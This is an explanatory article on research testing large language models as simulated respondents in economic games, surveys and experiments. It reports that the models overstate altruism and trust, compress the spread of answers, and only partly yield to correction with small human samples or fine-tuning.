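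The Global Preference Survey is closer to the economic games because it measures altruism and trust, along with attitudes to risk, waiting and returning favours. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports a virtual version with about 70,000 profiles from 74 countries. Two of the eight models it lists are GPT-4o mini with prompts in different languages, and the others include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

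Each prompt, usually written in the local language, gave the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills. Two questions measured altruism by asking how willing the person was to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected sum they would donate. One question measured trust by asking how far the person assumes that others have only the best intentions.

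For each country, the researchers checked whether the people a model predicted to be more altruistic or more trusting really were. On average across the models, the correlation was positive in 92.5 percent of countries for altruism but only 50.7 percent for trust, about what guessing would produce. GPT-4o's correlation for trust was positive in only 22 percent, so in most countries the people it predicted to be more trusting tended to be less so.

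Even for altruism, the relationship was weak. People whose simulated altruism was one unit higher had real altruism only about 0.08 units higher, or 0.03 when compared with people of the same age, gender and cognitive skills.

We can't tell from these correlations whether simulated people are too altruistic. If a model added the same amount to everyone's altruism, the average would rise but every correlation would stay the same.

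The simulated answers had large errors in the differences between groups. Women in the real survey scored about 0.10 higher than men on altruism, but GPT-4o's simulated women scored 0.42 higher. All eight models exaggerated this difference, and seven of them also exaggerated how much more trusting women are. The models therefore made women look nobler relative to men than they really are, regardless of whether the overall average was too high.

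GPT-4o also got some differences between countries backwards. Real trust tended to be higher in countries further from the equator, while GPT-4o's simulated trust tended to be lower there. It reproduced only 13 of 35 published findings about differences between countries, the best result of any model.

The simulated answers were also much less varied. The trust question had 11 possible answers, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers varied most, used only about seven of them in a typical country.

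### Ideal families and favourite music

Researchers sometimes ask people to rate short descriptions, called vignettes, that differ in a few details, because it may be harder to guess which answer would look good than with direct questions. Vignettes may not help as much with models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of vignettes and reports that desirability effects are especially strong in models trained to follow instructions, and on subjects such as gender and race. That fits the earlier finding that aligned models describe social groups more kindly than base models do.

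*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli) used vignettes about ideal families that more than 11,000 people in China and the United States had rated. Like people, the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, gave higher ratings to families that communicate well, have the community's respect and earn more. But they gave more weight to harmony and respect than people did. Their ratings also varied less, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's ratings. A researcher who relied on them would overestimate how much people agree about the ideal family.

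The models in the Global Preference Survey exaggerated gender differences, while these models understated them. So researchers can't correct a simulation by assuming that it always exaggerates group differences or always understates them.

Models can also be biased towards positive answers when no answer is nobler than another. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to simulate 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 kinds of music they liked. Across 554,940 sets of answers, the simulated people liked more kinds of music than the real ones did. The models also caricatured the real links between musical taste, gender and race.

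Liking both opera and reggae isn't morally better than disliking them, so social desirability is only one possible explanation. The models may have learned to say yes, or to sound enthusiastic, whatever the subject. If so, the same habit could explain some apparently noble answers in other surveys, especially on questions where "yes" is also the kind answer.

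## Do simulated experiments inherit the bias, and can it be corrected?

Simulated experiments can inherit the bias and still give correct results. An experiment usually compares two groups, and if the model gives too much by the same amount in both, the difference between them can still be correct. Researchers can also correct a wrong average with a small sample of real people. But combining simulated and human data is hardly more precise than using the human data alone unless the model can predict which people will give more than others, which current models do poorly.

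### When does excess giving matter?

Suppose researchers want to know whether people give more to a stranger they will meet afterwards than to one they won't. The table compares people with three models, using invented numbers. The standardised effect is the difference in average giving between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the answers within each condition.

| | Gift if they won't meet | Gift if they will meet | Difference | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
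|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 25 points | 0.4 |
| Model A, always 15 points too generous | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 25 points | 0.4 |
| Model B, always splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points | none |
| Model C, too generous and too uniform | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 2.0 |

Model A has a level bias, meaning that its averages are wrong, but the error cancels when we subtract one condition from the other. Model B also has an effect bias, meaning that it gets the difference between conditions wrong. It gives half whether or not it has met the recipient, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that meeting makes no difference.

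Model C gets the difference right, but its answers vary only a fifth as much as people's, which makes the standardised effect five times too large. Researchers use standardised effects to decide how many people to recruit. If the true effect is 0.4, they need about 100 people in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Model C would put the effect at 2.0, which would lead them to recruit about six people per condition, far too few.

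Similar errors occur in practice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their digital twins in 12 classic experiments on judgement and choice. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers, and these twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In an experiment about choosing between gambles, the twins gave the same answer in both conditions, like Model B, while people showed an effect of 0.53. In another, about how people use background statistics, the effect was 3.85 for the twins and 0.85 for people. The twins' larger effect could come from a larger difference between conditions, a narrower spread of answers, or both.

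Across the 12 experiments, the twins' effect was too large in four, too small in three and absent in one. It was in the wrong direction in the other four, though close to zero in two of those. None of these experiments was an economic game about giving, so they don't show how often excess generosity distorts an effect. But they give little reason to assume that a model's errors will cancel out.

### Asking a model what people would do

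A researcher can ask a model to predict people's choices instead of choosing for itself. The model's predictions can differ a lot from its own choices, as GPT-4o's did in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. A single prediction can also describe a whole population, including the people who give nothing.

*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) tested such forecasts from four chatbots, using the instructions from 106 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing, recognised the three main types of dictator: those who keep everything, those who split evenly and those who give everything away. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o still expected too little self-interest and too much altruism.

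*Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, gives detailed figures for GPT-4 on a slightly larger set of 108 instructions. The researchers showed GPT-4 the original instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country concerned and estimate how many would make each choice. In the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6 percent on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent. It overestimated giving in 74 of those games.

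Much of the error came from the extremes. In the 41 experiments with full distributions, GPT-4 predicted that 22 percent of people would give everything, but only 8.5 percent did. It also predicted that 22 percent would give nothing, but 35 percent did. These forecasts still varied far more than ChatGPT-4's choices in Mei and colleagues' experiment, where it gave exactly half every time. Asking for a forecast therefore restored much of the missing variety, but the forecasts still overestimated generosity.

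The earlier version also reports that GPT-4 predicted too few even splits, 16 percent instead of 26. This result is doubtful because, in the paper's example, GPT-4 predicted that about 350 of 1,000 people would split evenly, but the list of recorded frequencies has no entry near 35 percent. The summary of the published version mentions only the errors about self-interest and altruism.

Six of the experiments show that level bias can be much larger than effect bias. In all six, the dictator had to transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions differed between experiments. When the verb was "boost", 5 percent of people chose the altruistic option, compared with 29 percent when the selfish choice was to "steal". GPT-4 predicted 37 percent and 55 percent. It overstated altruism by 32 and 26 points, but the difference it predicted between the two verbs was 18 points,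 not far below the real 24.

The forecast looks much worse as a ratio than as a difference. People were almost six times as likely to be altruistic with "steal" as with "boost", while GPT-4 expected them to be only one and a half times as likely. A constant shift cancels in a difference but not in a ratio, so level bias can still distort a claim that a change "doubles giving".

GPT-4 also correctly predicted that fewer dictators would give when they could take money from the other player. But it predicted an average gift of 17.6 percent in these games, while the real average was −16.7 percent, meaning people took more than they gave. An organisation that used this forecast to plan a fundraising campaign would get the direction of the change right but overestimate donations.

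GPT-4's optimism doesn't seem to depend on whether the experiments could have been in its training data. Capraro and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only papers online before 2021, when that data ended. The pattern also held when they kept only experiments in English-speaking countries. They mention alignment training as one possible cause but did not test it.

### Do personas make the results more human?

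Personas are the usual way to make simulated participants differ from each other. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested personas in dictator games with ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1. Each simulated player had a random age, gender, income, education and personality type, among other traits. Ma also varied whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger, whether the two would meet, and whether the dictator could take money, then checked whether each of 14 factors changed giving in the same direction that earlier research had found in people.

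Llama 3.1 405B matched people on 10 of the 14 factors, and GPT-4o on only 2. Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and half, with fewer in between than people's gifts. The results changed little when the models predicted what a person with the given traits would do instead of answering as that person. GPT-4o then matched people on 4 factors, and Llama 405B again on 10.

The models reproduced the effects of the experimental conditions better than those of personal traits. Eight of the ten gave more to a stranger they would meet, as people do, and most gave less when they could also take money from the recipient. The effects of income, gender and personality were inconsistent, even between models from the same family. On this evidence, a simulated dictator game is a better guide to how a change in the instructions affects giving than to how rich and poor people differ. But Ma's count covers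 only the direction of each effect, so a model could match people on every direction and still get every size wrong.

Personas can also exaggerate the differences between types of people. In the European survey simulation by Suchecki and Florès, the profiles accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The models relied heavily on a few cues, especially personal values, while real people's answers depend on many things that no profile mentions.

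A more successful simulation used no personas. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had three small open models play 121 versions of a two-player game. In some versions, cooperating was each player's best choice whatever the other did, while others were prisoner's dilemmas. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played the same versions in 2014.

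| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games | Correlation with the game-theoretic solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Only Llama came close to the human pattern, and it cooperated slightly less than people did. Qwen played more like the perfectly rational players assumed in game theory. Mistral cooperated much more than people and matched neither human nor perfectly rational play well. Llama's correlation of 0.89 means that it tended to cooperate more in the games where people cooperated more, but its cooperation rate in a given game typically differed from the human rate by about 18 percentage points.

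One possible reason this study was more successful than Ma's is that it set the models a different task. Cera Palatsi and colleagues wanted to reproduce how a crowd responds to changing payoffs, while much of Ma's test concerned how personal traits affect giving. A model could do the first well without being able to tell how an introverted teacher differs from an extroverted manager.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues also rewrote their instructions repeatedly until the answers made sense, avoided terms such as "opponent" and "cooperate", and explained that the aim was not to beat the other player. When they asked Llama only for its choice, its answers looked almost random. Its behaviour resembled people's only after they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors. Ma also excluded answers with incorrect payoffs, so discarding bad answers can't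 explain the whole difference between the studies.

The choice of model matters too. Versions of Llama 3.1 came closest to people in both studies, and the careful prompts did not make Qwen or Mistral behave like people. Without the festival data, a researcher would have had no way to choose between three models that predicted average cooperation of 40, 57 and 72 percent. A stronger test would use games that have no human data yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have simulated 320 such games with Llama and registered a plan to test the predictions on people.

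### How well do digital twins match real people?

The largest test of digital twins gave the model much more information than a persona contains. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring and news.

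The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. It was 0.15 when the model was given only demographic details, and 0.08 when it was given no information about the person. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

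Correlations between the twins' answers and those of the real people were higher than usual for outcomes about prosocial issues, conflict and personality, but lower where one answer was clearly more socially desirable. The twins were also more likely than the real people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. A model can put people in roughly the right order, which gives a high correlation, while making all of them too trusting. These results come from an exploratory analysis, so other studies need to confirm them.

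Peng and colleagues also found that twins can do better on a famous experiment than on a new one. People tend to keep a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the first. The dictator game is at least as famous, so success in simulating it may be weak evidence that the same model would accurately simulate an unfamiliar experiment on generosity.

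People's answers are much more predictable than the twins' correlation of 0.20 suggests. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether the correlation was low because people answered almost at random, using data from people who had answered the same 49 questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. It measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. About 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions, but the twins' predictions accounted for only about 5 percent.

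Ahn and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that predicts everyone will give the average human answer to the question. This rule was slightly more accurate than the simulated respondents in all four datasets they examined. It has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, but it uses no information about the person whose answer it predicts.

### Correcting the average with a small human sample

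Changing the prompt doesn't reliably correct the bias, because the same change can help one model and not another. Comparing the model with a small sample of real people and then correcting the model's average is more dependable.

Suppose 200 people play the dictator game and give $28 out of $100 on average, while their twins give $45. The twins are $17 too generous. If 10,000 twins of other people give $46 on average, we subtract $17 and get a corrected estimate of $29. The method removes a bias of any size, provided the 200 people are a random sample of the population we want to study.

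The 200 people had already given us an unbiased estimate of $28, but the twins can help if the sample happens to be unusual. Here the twins of the 200 people gave a dollar less than the other twins, which suggests that we may have picked slightly less generous people than average. Raising the estimate by a dollar improves it if more generous people have twins who give more, and otherwise just adds noise.

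We should therefore trust the adjustment only as far as the twins have earned it. Wang and colleagues use a formula with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × average of the extra simulated answers + average of (human answer − λ × the same person's simulated answer)

With λ = 1, this is the correction we just made. With λ = 0, it ignores the model and returns the human average. If the best weight is known, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, is

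r² / (1 + n/N)

where r is the correlation between people and their twins, n is the number of people and N is the number of extra twins. With unlimited twins, n/N shrinks to zero and only r² is left. A correlation of 0.20 then gives 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. In other words, 960 people with unlimited twins would give an estimate as precise as 1,000 people without them. To halve the number of people, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

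Using the full weight (λ = 1) can make the estimate less precise than using the people alone. If the correlation is 0.20 and the standard deviation of the twins' answers is 60 percent of the people's, the full weight increases the variance by about 12 percent. The best weight in this case is about a third, which would raise our estimate from $28 to about $28.33 instead of $29.

In the extreme case of a model that always splits evenly, the twins would give $50 in both groups, and the correction would subtract $22 and return exactly the $28 that the people gave. This would remove all of the excess generosity, but the model would add no information to the estimate.

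### Does the correction work for experiments?

Experiments make the problem harder, because the twins have to predict who gives more or less than others in the same condition. Getting the average effect right doesn't help. One of the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues examined tested how people respond to different wordings of the same choice. The standardised effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between people and their twins within each condition was 0.003, so using the twins would barely reduce the number of human participants needed.

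The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7 percent. In that experiment, however, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. The median correlation was only 0.03.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90 percent of the people it needed. This would require a correlation of at least about 0.32. They repeated the test 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never made up the difference.

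They then turned to how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate the other party's hostility towards them, a subject on which the model had more relevant information. GPT-5.4's estimates were off by an average of 26 points. A correction based on 115 real people reduced this error to 7 points, and one based on 500 people reduced it to 4. But no model they tested reduced the variance by more than 6.9 percent, even with the best weight calculated from the full human dataset. When they had to estimate the weight from a small sample, the result was often less precise than using the human data alone.

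The correction failed for Llama 4 Scout, which was still about 29 points off with 500 people. Wang and colleagues calculated the correction for one group of Americans and applied it to simulated members of another, which works only if the model makes similar errors for both groups. So a researcher who measures a model's excess giving among students can't assume the same correction will work for older adults, who give more.

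Another approach is to change the mix of simulated people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Horton told copies of GPT-3 to be selfish, to maximise the total payoff or to dislike inequality. To reproduce human choices, the simulated population had to be about 52 percent selfish, 32 percent focused on the total payoff and 15 percent averse to inequality. Choosing the shares to fit the human data guarantees a reasonable match, so the mix is useful only if it also predicts what people do in other games.

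### Training models on human answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on people's answers. Ahn and colleagues compared twins that used the ordinary GPT-4.1 with twins that used a version fine-tuned on participants' earlier survey answers. They tested both on the new studies by Peng and colleagues.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with people's | 63% | 93% |
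| Correlation between the model's and people's average answers across questions | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Average error in those averages, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| Share of variation between people recovered, beyond a general tendency to answer high or low | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning almost removed the variance compression. If a model gets the difference between two conditions right, a spread 63 percent as large as people's makes the standardised effect about 1.6 times too large, while a spread of 93 percent makes it only about 1.1 times too large. But the averages became much less accurate, and the model became worse at predicting how each person would answer. GPT-4.1-mini, tested on other questions, also became worse at predicting individuals after fine-tuning.

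Training on experiments has a different weakness. Ahn and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5 14B that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. One accounted for 7.6 percent of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. For the other, the figure fell from 3.7 to 1.8 percent. These drops suggest that much of what the models had learned applied only to the experiments they had seen. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, also accounted for 1.8 percent in the new experiments, though the comparison is not exact because it is a different model.

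These results do not necessarily conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that training on psychology experiments made Centaur better at predicting people's choices in new tasks, because predicting what people usually choose is a different task from predicting how one person will differ from the rest. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may have been the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the format of their questions.

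Researchers may not need a language model once they have enough human answers to the question they are studying. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict the others'. With training data from about 180 people, it matched the digital twins' correlation. Even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 earlier answers may contain limited information about how people will answer new questions.
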